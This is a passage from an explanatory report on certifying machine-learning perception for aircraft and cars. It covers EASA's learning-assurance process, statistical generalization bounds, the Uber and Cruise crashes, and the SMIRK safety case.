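Li and colleagues found 423 assumptions and gave each at least one label, for a total of 637 labels. Over half the labels (53.8%) concerned the model, such as how it simplifies the system. Only 8.5%, or about 54, concerned sensing or perception. Perception assumptions also made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind performance guarantees. Li and colleagues conclude that many analyses assume accurate sensing without saying so.

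The count can't show how often this happens. Some of the systems may hardly depend on perception, and some assumptions about sensors may have been counted under the broad label "system abstraction". Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their sample probably contains too few papers on perception. Still, anyone reading a safety proof for a camera-driven system should check whether it states a limit on the camera's errors, and be suspicious if it doesn't.

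They cite as a good example a controller whose proof requires that at most *k* of any *m* consecutive measurements go missing. An engineer can count missing measurements while the system runs. Wrong measurements are harder to count, because a frame in which the detector overlooks a pedestrian still arrives on time.

Li and colleagues recommend stating the minimum detection rate that a guarantee needs and showing how the result changes if the rate is lower. They also recommend separating two kinds of chance. For example, an engineer might claim with 99% confidence, based on the data collected, that at least 95% of journeys will be safe. The 99% allows for the chance that the data were misleading, while the 95% allows for some journeys being unsafe.

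### A statistical certificate

Levy and Perl would give up the world model and estimate the failure rate by sampling. In the first stage of their proposal, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability *δ* and a range *ε* of disturbances, such as glare, that the system must withstand. In the second, the developer uses Levy and Perl's sampling tools to show that the system's failure rate is below *δ*. The tools need only the network's outputs, so an outside body can test a commercial system without seeing its parameters, and repeat the test after each update. Perhaps the proposal's greatest merit is that the first stage makes the public authority decide openly how much risk is acceptable.

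They illustrate it with a camera for emergency braking. The total risk is a weighted sum over the types of disturbance:

*P*(total) ≈ Σ *ωᵢ* × *P*(failure | *εᵢ*) ≤ *δ*

Here *ωᵢ* is how often the car meets disturbance *i*. Levy and Perl set *δ* at one failure in a billion hours but report no measured failure rates, so the figures below are invented.

| Disturbance | Share of driving time | Failures per billion hours of exposure | Contribution |
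|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 5% | 10 | 0.5 |
| Scratched lens | 1% | 20 | 0.2 |
| Sensor noise | 100% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 0.9 |

This camera would pass. If glare turned out to affect 10% of driving time, the total would rise to 1.4 and the camera would fail, so the certificate depends on the estimates of how often each disturbance occurs as well as on the network. The sum also leaves out combinations, such as glare on a scratched lens, unless someone adds them as separate disturbances.

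A tool called gRoMA estimates each failure probability by running RoMA, the tool tested on the ACAS Xu networks, on each image in a sample. It then averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error using Hoeffding's inequality, which was also used to calculate the 381 simulated runs for TaxiNet. Levy and Perl note that developers can use the inequality to calculate in advance how many samples they need, but they don't give the number for their own target. A margin of one in a billion with 99% confidence requires ln(200)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.6 quintillion, images. At a million images per second, the test would take about 84,000 years. They warn that the inequality is very conservative, and counting failures directly would require about 4.6 billion images with no failures. Their target is also per hour while the test is per image, and they don't explain how to convert between them.

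Levy and Perl also acknowledge that random sampling can miss a small region of inputs where the network fails badly, and that the certificate no longer applies if conditions leave the agreed range. If the network's scores don't follow the normal distribution that RoMA assumes, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range until the scores do, and declaring the rest uncertified. The uncertified part might well contain the conditions in which the network is least predictable.

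Another limit is that gRoMA tests only images that the network classifies correctly before noise is added, so it measures how easily noise makes a correct answer wrong. If a detector missed every pedestrian in a dark coat at night, even with a clean lens and no glare, the test would exclude those images and the detector could still receive its certificate.

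## European rules for certifying machine learning in aircraft

Levy and Perl would certify a network by its outputs alone. Aviation regulators also want to know how its developers chose the data, trained the network and installed it on the aircraft. In July 2019, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft for the EU, began working out what to ask for, in a ten-month project with Daedalean, a Swiss company developing a camera-based landing aid.

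The project's 2020 report introduced learning assurance, a set of controlled steps meant to give confidence in a trained model. EASA called the report a first major step, but acknowledged that it relied on certain assumptions and a single use case. The agency has since expanded the idea into a long list of objectives in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, whose second issue dates from March 2024. Developers can use the paper to see what to expect, but it isn't binding.

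Daedalean's aid is for pilots of small aircraft landing by day in clear weather. A neural network finds the runway in images from a camera on the nose, then locates its four corners. Ordinary software calculates the aircraft's position from the corners and smooths the result over time. It shows how far the aircraft is from the correct path, and the pilot does the flying.

### The W-shaped process

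Conventional aircraft development follows a V. Engineers work down from requirements for the whole aircraft to individual pieces of code, then back up through tests of each piece and finally of the whole. A trained network has no low-level requirements, so EASA and Daedalean inserted a second V for data and training, which turns the V into a W. The concept paper applies the process to the landing aid, using the 2020 study and a 2022 FAA report on flight tests:

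1. **Requirements.** Engineers state the conditions in which the network must work. For the landing aid, these include altitude, glide slope, sideways offset, distance from the runway, time of day and weather, as well as the brightness and contrast of the image.
2. **Data management.** The team collects images across those conditions, and people mark the four runway corners in each one. Several people label and check independently, and inspectors review the labels using ISO 2859-1, a standard for sampling goods in a factory.
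3. **Training.** Engineers document the architecture, the loss function and the expected performance. They repeat the training on different subsets of the images to check that the score doesn't depend on a few of them.
4. **Verification of the trained model.** A separate group prepares the test images, and nobody labels them until the test phase, so the developers can't tune the network to them. Engineers then compare the errors on runways the network saw in training with those on new runways.
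5. **Implementation.** Engineers convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits, and record every change.
6. **Verification on the target hardware.** They test accuracy on that computer, because the conversion may have changed it, and measure running time and memory use.

An independent check then confirms that the team used the data properly throughout. How the team splits the data in step 2 matters because consecutive frames of one landing are almost identical. A network could score well on test frames just by remembering the runway, much as the pneumonia network scored well by recognising the hospital. Daedalean therefore included test images of runways that never appeared in training.

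Step 4 also has to convert pixels into metres. Suppose the camera has 100 pixels per degree and the runway is 30 metres wide. From 3 kilometres away, the runway is about 57 pixels wide, and an error of one pixel changes the estimated distance by about 52 metres. From 300 metres away, the same error changes it by half a metre. Engineers can therefore tell little about the guidance from an average pixel error until they know at what distance the errors occur. The landing study included an analysis of this kind.

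The example has important gaps. The landing studies never set out complete requirements, which EASA says would be a central part of a real assessment. For lack of time, the flight tests ran on ordinary graphics processors not certified for aircraft, so steps 5 and 6 have a plan but no results. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, examine both steps in a follow-up project on detecting other aircraft by camera, and include an appendix on graphics processors. The concept paper nevertheless assumes, for the sake of the example, that the developer can fully meet all the other objectives, and therefore concludes that the landing aid needs no extra layer of protection.

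### What a generalization bound says

EASA asks applicants for "quantifiable generalisation bounds". A generalization bound is an upper limit on a network's error rate on new images, calculated from its error rate on images the engineers already have. The bound holds at a stated confidence level, and only if the old and new images were sampled independently under the same conditions.

One kind of bound uses the training images. Suppose training can produce any of |*H*| different networks, and there are *n* training images. Then, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

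true error ≤ training error + √((ln|*H*| + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*)

This bound holds for all possible networks at once, so it holds for whichever one the training program picks. If a network has a million weights and each takes up 32 bits, there are up to 2^(32,000,000) possible networks, and ln|*H*| is about 22 million. With 100,000 training images, the square root comes to about 10.5. The error rate is then guaranteed to be at most 1,050 percentage points above the training error, which is true of any network. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 4.4 billion images.

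The bound is so loose because it has to cover the worst network that the architecture allows, including one that has memorised its training images and learned nothing else. Adebayo and colleagues produced such networks by training on shuffled labels. Tighter bounds take account of which networks training is likely to produce, but for large networks they are usually still far above the measured error.

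The other kind of bound uses held-back test images. The engineers fix the network before they look at these images, so the bound has no ln|*H*| term and does not depend on the network's size. The table gives the margins at 95% confidence.

| Images | Networks covered | Margin above the measured error |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 training images | Any with a million 32-bit weights | 1,050 points |
| 10,000 independent test images | One, fixed beforehand | 1.2 points |
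| 10,000 independent test images | The best of 1,000 tried on them | 2.2 points |
| 10,000 test images from 100 landings | One, fixed beforehand | 12 points |

The third row shows why Cima and colleagues warn that engineers must carefully control any comparison of several models on the test images. In the last row, each landing counts as one independent trial because its frames share the same runway, light and weather. Adding more frames from the same hundred landings would not reduce the margin.

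According to the concept paper, the landing aid's guarantees combine the two kinds of bound. Nearly all of their strength must come from the test images. *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023) also uses a statistical approach. It tries to use a verifier that works with any type of model as the basis for a complete certification argument for vision-based landing.

### From images to flight hours

Even a tight bound would not be expressed in failures per flight hour, the unit that aircraft safety limits use. EASA assumes that the landing aid could contribute to failures up to "hazardous", the second most severe class. On a large airliner, such a failure may occur at most about once in 10 million flight hours, though the limits for small aircraft are looser.

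Suppose each flight lasts an hour and ends with a two-minute approach, during which the camera takes ten images a second. A network that misplaces a corner in 1% of images then makes 12 errors per flight hour, which is 120 million times the permitted rate of hazardous failures. No improvement in training could reduce the error rate that much. Most of these errors are harmless, however, because the tracking software combines each image with earlier ones, so a corner misplaced for a tenth of a second barely changes the guidance.

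Tracking doesn't help when the error persists. Suppose that in one landing out of 1,000, low sun on a wet runway causes the network to make errors all the way down. To limit failures to one in 10 million landings, something else would have to catch all but one in 10,000 of these cases.

A runtime monitor could catch the network's errors during flight. Cima and colleagues call it an essential prerequisite to check that incoming images resemble those the engineers planned for, because performance guarantees don't apply to other images. The landing aid switches off its guidance when it detects an unfamiliar image or estimates that its uncertainty is high. Engineers also need evidence that the monitor works. By the 3/*n* rule, they would have to see it catch 30,000 persistent errors without a miss to show that it misses fewer than one in 10,000. If one such error occurs per 1,000 landings, that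 would take 30 million landings, as many as testing the whole system directly. They can reduce this number by staging difficult landings in a simulator, but only for difficulties they have thought of. The monitor may also fail on the same images as the network. For example, ODIN, a method the landing study used to look for unfamiliar images, relies on a network's own output scores.

A second sensor is more promising. If satellite navigation is badly wrong in one landing out of 10,000, and its errors are independent of the camera's, both are wrong together only once in 10 million landings. Engineers could demonstrate the two rates separately, with about 3,000 failure-free landings for the camera and 30,000 for satellite navigation. This reduction in testing depends entirely on the sensors failing independently, which redundant software did not do in the experiment that Butler and Finelli cite.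 Independence is more plausible here because sunlight doesn't affect satellite signals, but a steep valley could both cast a shadow across the runway and block some of the satellites.

When the two sensors disagree, the system can't determine which one is right, so it needs a safe way to stop giving guidance. This is easy for this landing aid because it only works in clear daylight, when the pilot can see the runway and land without it. If the network steered the aircraft through an autopilot, switching off the guidance close to the ground could be dangerous, and EASA says designers would then have to consider more severe failures.

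### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

The concept paper treats explainability as two separate tasks. Engineers and accident investigators need to find out why a network behaved as it did, and they have the time and tools to do so. Pilots need to know within seconds whether to rely on what they see.

The developer must choose and document methods of explanation for engineers. The landing study used heat maps to look for shortcuts, such as relying on a marking found on only one runway or on a building beside the runway. Given how heat maps performed on X-rays, a highlighted hangar would be a good reason to edit the hangar out of the image and check whether the predicted runway corners move.

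The aircraft must record enough data for investigators to reconstruct what happened. The landing aid can store its images and outputs together with readings from other sensors. If storage is limited, EASA would allow it to keep only the outputs, or only the data from moments when sensors disagree or uncertainty is high. This seems risky, because investigators might then have no image to help them explain a confident mistake that no other sensor contradicted, which is the most dangerous kind.

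Explanations for pilots must be clear and valid, and the system must warn pilots of unsafe operating conditions in time for them to react. The prototype display shows a magnified picture of the runway with the detected corners marked on it. EASA calls this a powerful explanation, because the guidance will be accurate if the corners are in the right place. The picture doesn't show why the network put them there, but a pilot can check them against the runway. Doctors can't check most heat maps this way. The check works less well if the network outlines the wrong runway, or a taxiway beside the right one, and the pilot has to make it during one of the busiest parts of the flight. In a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) acknowledged that just placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

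### Formal methods for a bearing

EASA also studied whether mathematical proofs could meet some of its objectives. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, its April 2023 study with Collins Aerospace, tested this on a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Maintenance crews use the estimate on the ground, so an error wouldn't immediately endanger a flight.

The study used formal methods, supported by statistics, to examine the quality of the data and the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. Formal methods suit the bearing application because engineers can specify how the estimate should behave. They might require that it never rises when a sign of wear increases and everything else stays the same. A verifier can then search the whole permitted range of measurements for a counterexample, as with ACAS Xu. Cofer (2023), presenting the work for Collins, described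 formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" for a set of key certification objectives.

A landing camera is much harder to verify because the correct position of the runway's corners can't be written as a formula in pixels. A proof could cover only weaker properties, such as that small changes in brightness move the estimated corners by less than a pixel. EASA concluded that the tools need to scale better before developers can use them on models with many inputs. It planned to use the study's results in MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning that it had launched in May 2022. EASA chose three test cases for MLEAP: speech recognition for air traffic control, ACAS Xu and the inspection of aircraft parts by camera.

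Collins has since tried to replace statistical generalization bounds, which hold only at a given confidence level, with mathematical guarantees. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents one such method. Any such guarantee must assume something about the correct answers between the tested points, because they can't be determined from the network alone. For a bearing, engineers might assume that a slight increase in vibration shortens its life only slightly. They could then test a fine grid of measurements and bound the error between the tested points. Two photographs of runways usually differ too much, pixel by pixel, for such an assumption to be useful.

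### The rules in December 2026

None of this is binding yet. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft of general specifications for trustworthy AI. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first of two stages, covering AI that assists people or works in a team with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the public could comment until March and that EASA had not published its responses as of September.

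The second proposal will adapt the general specifications to particular fields of aviation. EASA had planned it for 2026, but it had not appeared by September either. It is the larger job, since EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets the terms for the rulemaking, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, from initial airworthiness to ground handling.

Meanwhile, the agency has moved on to systems that need less supervision. In June 2026 it proposed a third issue of the concept paper, open for comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) says this issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Such a system couldn't rely on a pilot to look out of the window when it switches itself off.

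EASA's proposals also respond to the EU AI Act, which imposes requirements on "high-risk" systems, including many safety components. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, says the law is needed partly because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. The Act does not ban opaque systems, but Section 2 of Chapter III requires high-risk systems to have risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, automatic logs, information for users, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The rule on data is probably the most demanding for a perception system. Training and test images must be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The Act sets no maximum error rate for detecting a runway or a pedestrian.

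These requirements apply to aircraft indirectly, much as they do to cars. Under Article 108 of the Act, they "shall be taken into account" when the EU adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. An aircraft manufacturer will therefore have to satisfy the aviation rules, and how much protection those rules provide depends on how EASA turns phrases such as "appropriate accuracy" into requirements an inspector can check.

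Medical devices, including X-ray classifiers, come under the Act more directly, but later than lawmakers first intended. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, took effect in July 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, it postponed the requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. It also moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards weren't ready.

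Aviation also has no finished standard for machine learning yet. Regulations usually state what a developer must achieve, and an industry standard such as DO-178C describes an accepted way of achieving it. A joint committee of two standards bodies, the European EUROCAE and the American SAE International, has been writing an equivalent for machine learning since 2019. It is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls it the first international standard of its kind.

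SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August 2025 presentation of the draft standard, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The committee missed that target, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Documents with supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027, so the first developers to use the standard may have to work without them. The page also describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which is wrong for a network with frozen weights.

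### A sound process and a safe product

A developer could follow every step of the W-shaped process and still produce a dangerous network. Suppose two teams use the same images and process but start training from different random weights. Their process records would look the same, and both networks misplace the runway corners in 1% of test images. But one network makes its mistakes in scattered frames, where the tracking software smooths them out, while the other makes them in every frame of a landing on a runway with snow along its edges.

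Following DO-178C carefully doesn't guarantee a safe product either, but an inspector can read the code and judge it against the requirement it traces to. Records of a training run don't let an inspector judge the weights this way, so they support a weaker conclusion about the finished product.

In its September 2026 paper, EASA replies that a model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and the learning process behind it. This is a convincing reason to require process evidence. Only records, not the finished network, can show whether the developers tuned it on the test images or whether the test runways also appeared in training. Without a sound process, nobody can know what a test score means. For example, if the developers used 10,000 independent test images to pick the best of 1,000 networks, the margin on the error rate is 2.2 percentage points instead of 1.2.

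The agency also relies on testing as well as process. In the landing example, the developers would rely little on the quality of the training software and would mostly verify the network as it runs on the aircraft's computer. A careful analysis of the errors in each landing could then reveal the problem with the second team's network, if the test images included runways with snow along their edges. If they didn't, neither the process nor the test would reveal it unless someone had listed snow among the operating conditions at the start.

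Some American researchers would start from the properties of the product. In a 2026 report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues apply an approach called Overarching Properties to an AI system that lines an aircraft up with the runway. The approach leaves the steps to the developer, who has to argue that the specified behaviour is what people need, that the system behaves that way in foreseeable conditions, and that anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm. A developer of ordinary software can make the last argument by finding the code that no requirement calls for. Nobody can list what else a neural network has learned, so the argument has to rest on tests, limits on what the network can control, and the monitors around it.

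## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and what a safety case must show

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a multi-lane road. A missing requirement was part of the cause. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's logs in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

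### The last 5.6 seconds

The car had eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Software combined their data and classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a "goal" that depended on its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, usually had the goal of continuing along that lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software predicted that they would stay where they were.

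Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its earlier positions. The woman's class changed many times:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown (from lidar) | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two paths above |
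| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

After most of these changes in classification, the software treated the pedestrian as a new, stationary object. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to use her recent positions, it predicted that she would move along the neighbouring lane, because that was the goal it assigned to objects of that class. The software did not predict that she would be in front of the car until the last 1.5 seconds before impact.

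At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds she was fully in the car's path and steering could no longer avoid her. The software detected an emergency but didn't brake. Uber had built in a one-second delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

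When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car could not avoid the collision within the limits Uber had set on braking. Uber had designed the system to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually in such cases, and not to brake hard to soften the impact. The operator had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact. She took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

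The NTSB's figures can be used to estimate roughly how the wrong predictions and the delay affected the outcome. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second. The software could slow it by at most 7 metres per second every second, and had to build up to that rate over 1.4 seconds, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It was 74 metres from the point of impact when the software first predicted that the "vehicle" would stay in the next lane, and about 47 metres away when it made the same prediction for the "bicycle". A correct prediction on either occasion would have left enough room to stop, though only just on the second.

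At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car had about 22 metres left to travel. Tempe's police determined that it could slow by about 9 metres per second each second on that road, which would have stopped it in 21 metres if the brakes had acted instantly. Brakes take a few tenths of a second to act, so the car would probably still have hit her, but at roughly half the speed or less.

### What the logs could explain

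The investigators could explain how the car failed without knowing why its opaque classifier mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. They had a record of the object's class, its predicted path and the car's planned action at each moment, and Uber could tell them the rules that connected these. This record existed because each stage of the software passed readable output to the next. A single network that turned images directly into steering and braking would not have left one.

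The system reported no sensor or software failures during the trip and did what its designers had specified. The NTSB found that the design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The software assigned these pedestrians no goal, such as crossing the road. It could still predict from a pedestrian's speed that she would cross, but only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman the car hit as one.

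Checking the software against its requirements would not have revealed this gap, because tracing would have found nothing wrong and tests derived from the requirements would have passed. Finding it was a task for validation, which checks whether the requirements themselves are right.

Information about jaywalkers was available inside Uber. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the system was driving, and Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for these encounters. The fleet had driven the same route about 50,000 times. But when an operator braked for a jaywalker, that prevented the crash that would have exposed the gap in how the system handled jaywalkers.

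After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, to treat crossing the road as a possible goal for any pedestrian, and to brake without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian from 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The simulation is good evidence that Uber fixed this failure, but much weaker evidence that the software can handle other unusual road users, because the engineers knew the scenario when they made the changes.

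### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, also failed to interpret what was happening around it. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from reports Cruise commissioned. A human driver hit a pedestrian in the next lane, and she ended up in the taxi's path. The taxi had predicted movements for her and the other car that were consistent with a collision, but its software didn't account for collisions between other road users. The taxi then lost track of her. It could have avoided her completely by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, but it ran her over and stopped.

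About a twentieth of a second later, the taxi started moving again. It had misclassified the collision as a side impact and was pulling over to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, as it was designed to do after a minor crash. It dragged the woman about 6 metres. She survived with severe injuries.

The engineering consultancy Exponent identified no hardware or software failure in the Cruise robotaxi. Exponent found that the car had incorrectly determined its own location, the woman's location and which part of the car had hit her, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Koopman argues that after a likely collision with a pedestrian, the car should at least have waited for a remote assistant's approval before moving. The car's fallback depended on the same faulty perception that had caused the collision.

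### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is supposed to expose such assumptions before anyone gets hurt. It consists of a claim about safety, evidence, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. Engineers usually divide the main claim into smaller ones until a test or analysis can support each one. They often draw the result as a tree, with the assumptions written beside the claims that depend on them.

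A simple safety case for Uber's test car might have looked like this:

- **Claim:** The car is acceptably safe on its Tempe test routes with an operator on board.
- **Argument:** In an emergency, either the software avoids the collision or the operator takes over in time.
- **Evidence about the operator:** She passed a driving test and trained with dummies on a closed course, and company rules told her to keep her hands near the wheel and her foot above the brake.

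*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) uses the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a claim, and distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false. For example, video from the night of the crash shows that the operator was looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, a closed-course test shows that a trainee who expects dummies can react to them, but it can't show that this operator would still stay alert after completing the route 73 times with the system driving.

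The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. In autumn 2017 Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two companies' radars were likely to interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, assuming ideal sensors. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. A safety case would have had to justify removing this protection while relying on a single operator.

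### The published safety case for SMIRK

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete safety case for the machine learning in SMIRK, a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. SMIRK exists only in a simulator, and they stress that nobody should use it in a real vehicle. They followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) present in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It has six stages:

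1. Decide which of the system's safety requirements depend on machine learning.
2. Turn these into requirements that engineers can test the network against.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the network and test it during development.
5. Test it on separate data that had no influence on training.
6. Install it in the system and test the whole.

Each stage produces its own argument and evidence. For SMIRK, the result was 34 documents, datasets and other items.

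When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If the network finds one, a runtime monitor checks whether the person in the image resembles the training data, and a few simple rules check whether the detection is physically plausible. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks.

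The operational design domain is deliberately narrow. It covers single-lane country roads with clear markings, in daylight and clear weather, at up to 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed. The Tempe crash would have been outside this domain, if only because it happened at night.

SMIRK's main safety requirement is that it brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The two hazards are therefore missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking" for something else. The team judged a missed pedestrian to be more severe, but ghost braking to be harder for the driver to counteract.

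### SMIRK's data

The data had to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and the team set specific requirements for each of these properties. For example, the images had to show pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres, and no box drawn around a pedestrian could be more than 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. A program generated 4,928 scenarios that each had one of eight simulated people, and 100 that had a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder.

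The team trained the network on two men and a woman. They saved a boy, another woman and a male road worker for the final verification, which a separate group of engineers carried out.

To count as complete, the dataset had to include images of every type of pedestrian in the design domain. But the team drew up the list of types from the simulator's catalogue, which has no pedestrians who use a wheelchair or push a bicycle. The dataset can therefore be complete without covering the kinds of people a car would meet on a real country road.

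### What the monitor rejected

The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses the part of the image containing the detected pedestrian to 1,024 numbers and then tries to rebuild the picture from them. Because it has learned only from the training images, it should reconstruct people who resemble those in the images well and other things badly. The monitor averages the squared error over all pixels, and if the result exceeds 0.004, it rejects the image and SMIRK doesn't brake. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), this threshold corresponds to a typical error of about 0.06. Once rejected, an object stays rejected, whatever later images show.

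The table gives results from the final verification.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

Without the monitor, SMIRK would have failed the requirement on false positives. The monitor rejected every geometric shape and cut false positives within 80 metres from 330 to 23. In most of the remaining cases, the network had detected a distant child but drawn the bounding box inaccurately, and braking would have been right.

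But the monitor also raised the number of missed pedestrians within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. According to the published counts, all the extra misses were within 50 metres, and 92% of them were images of the road worker. This was probably because the monitor was built to reject anything unfamiliar, and he looked unlike the three people in the training images.

We can't see from the average how badly this affected the road worker. Borg and colleagues singled out children as the most troublesome group and showed that the system missed only 0.81% of them within 50 metres. For the road worker, the counts imply a miss rate of over 8%, above the limit of 7%. That limit applies only to the average over all pedestrians, but under another requirement SMIRK must recognise pedestrians regardless of their appearance.

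When the monitor rejects a pedestrian, SMIRK leaves the braking to the driver. This is more reasonable than Uber's reliance on its operator, because SMIRK's driver is driving the car. But it doesn't help when the driver hasn't seen the pedestrian, which is when automatic braking is most useful.

The monitor has two other weaknesses. It was unreliable within 10 metres, so the team switched it off at that range. It also examines only the area around the detected object, which may make it less able to detect that the car has left its design domain. An early version that examined the whole image had shown promise in detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but the team narrowed the area because the background hid the differences between people and shapes.

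### What rests on simulation

The team then tested the whole system. They identified 2,430 combinations of conditions for pedestrians, such as who the pedestrian is, how far away they are, and how fast the car is going. They chose 25 test scenarios intended to cover every pair of conditions at least once. This approach needs far fewer tests, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are present together.

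SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. SMIRK also passed repeat runs with small random changes, and never braked for a geometric shape. The road worker appeared in four scenarios, or eight runs including the repeats. Even if these runs were independent trials, eight successes would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 31%.

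All of SMIRK's test results come from the simulator, which produces the images, the radar signals and the car's braking. Borg and colleagues discuss the limits of this. Nothing appears in a simulated scene unless someone adds it, so the network has learned little about what isn't a pedestrian. Training on real roads would also expose it to animals, signposts and shadows. Every simulated pedestrian has the same radar signature, and the shapes share a much simpler one. In earlier work, some of the same researchers ran very similar tests in two simulators and got considerably different results.

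The case also depends on the team having defined the safety requirements correctly, which no simulation could test. That work comes before AMLAS begins, so a case built this way could inherit a gap like Uber's. SMIRK's own requirements cover only upright people, so they wouldn't apply to someone who had just been knocked down, like the woman in San Francisco.

### Standards for road vehicles

The established car safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough. Under it, engineers test the dangerous scenarios they know about, then look for unknown ones and estimate how likely the car is to meet any that remain. It is the standard closest to the problem in Tempe, and SMIRK's developers used it to derive their requirements before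 applying AMLAS.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle. It lists many hazards and pitfalls that the case must address, but mostly leaves the choice of tests and designs to the developer. Koopman, who led the drafting, meant the lists to prompt developers to consider things they might overlook. Such a list can include jaywalkers but will miss hazards that nobody has thought of yet.

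ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a provisional specification that adds guidance on AI. It applies to safety-related AI in series-production vehicles and covers the risk that inadequate AI outputs make the vehicle behave dangerously. It describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue that this risk is acceptable. It focuses on machine learning but doesn't cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

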